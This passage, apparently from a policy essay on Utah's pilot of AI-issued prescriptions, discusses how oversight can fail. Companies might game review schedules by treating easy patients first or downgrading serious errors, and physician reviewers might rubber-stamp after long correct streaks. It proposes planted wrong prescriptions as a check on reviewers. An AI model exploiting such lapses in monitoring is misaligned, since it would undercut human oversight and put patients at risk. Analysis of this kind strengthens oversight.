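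Companies could evade a schedule by treating the easiest patients first or by classifying serious mistakes as minor ones. The reviewing physicians may also start to approve everything after a few hundred correct prescriptions in a row, which would make the results look good even if the AI performed badly. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones, and stopping them before they reach a pharmacy, would show whether the physicians were still checking prescriptions.

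The state's oversight also needs upkeep. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has added three AI pilots, covering acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. If the same few officials have to oversee all of them, each company will get less scrutiny, even if the company keeps to its schedule.
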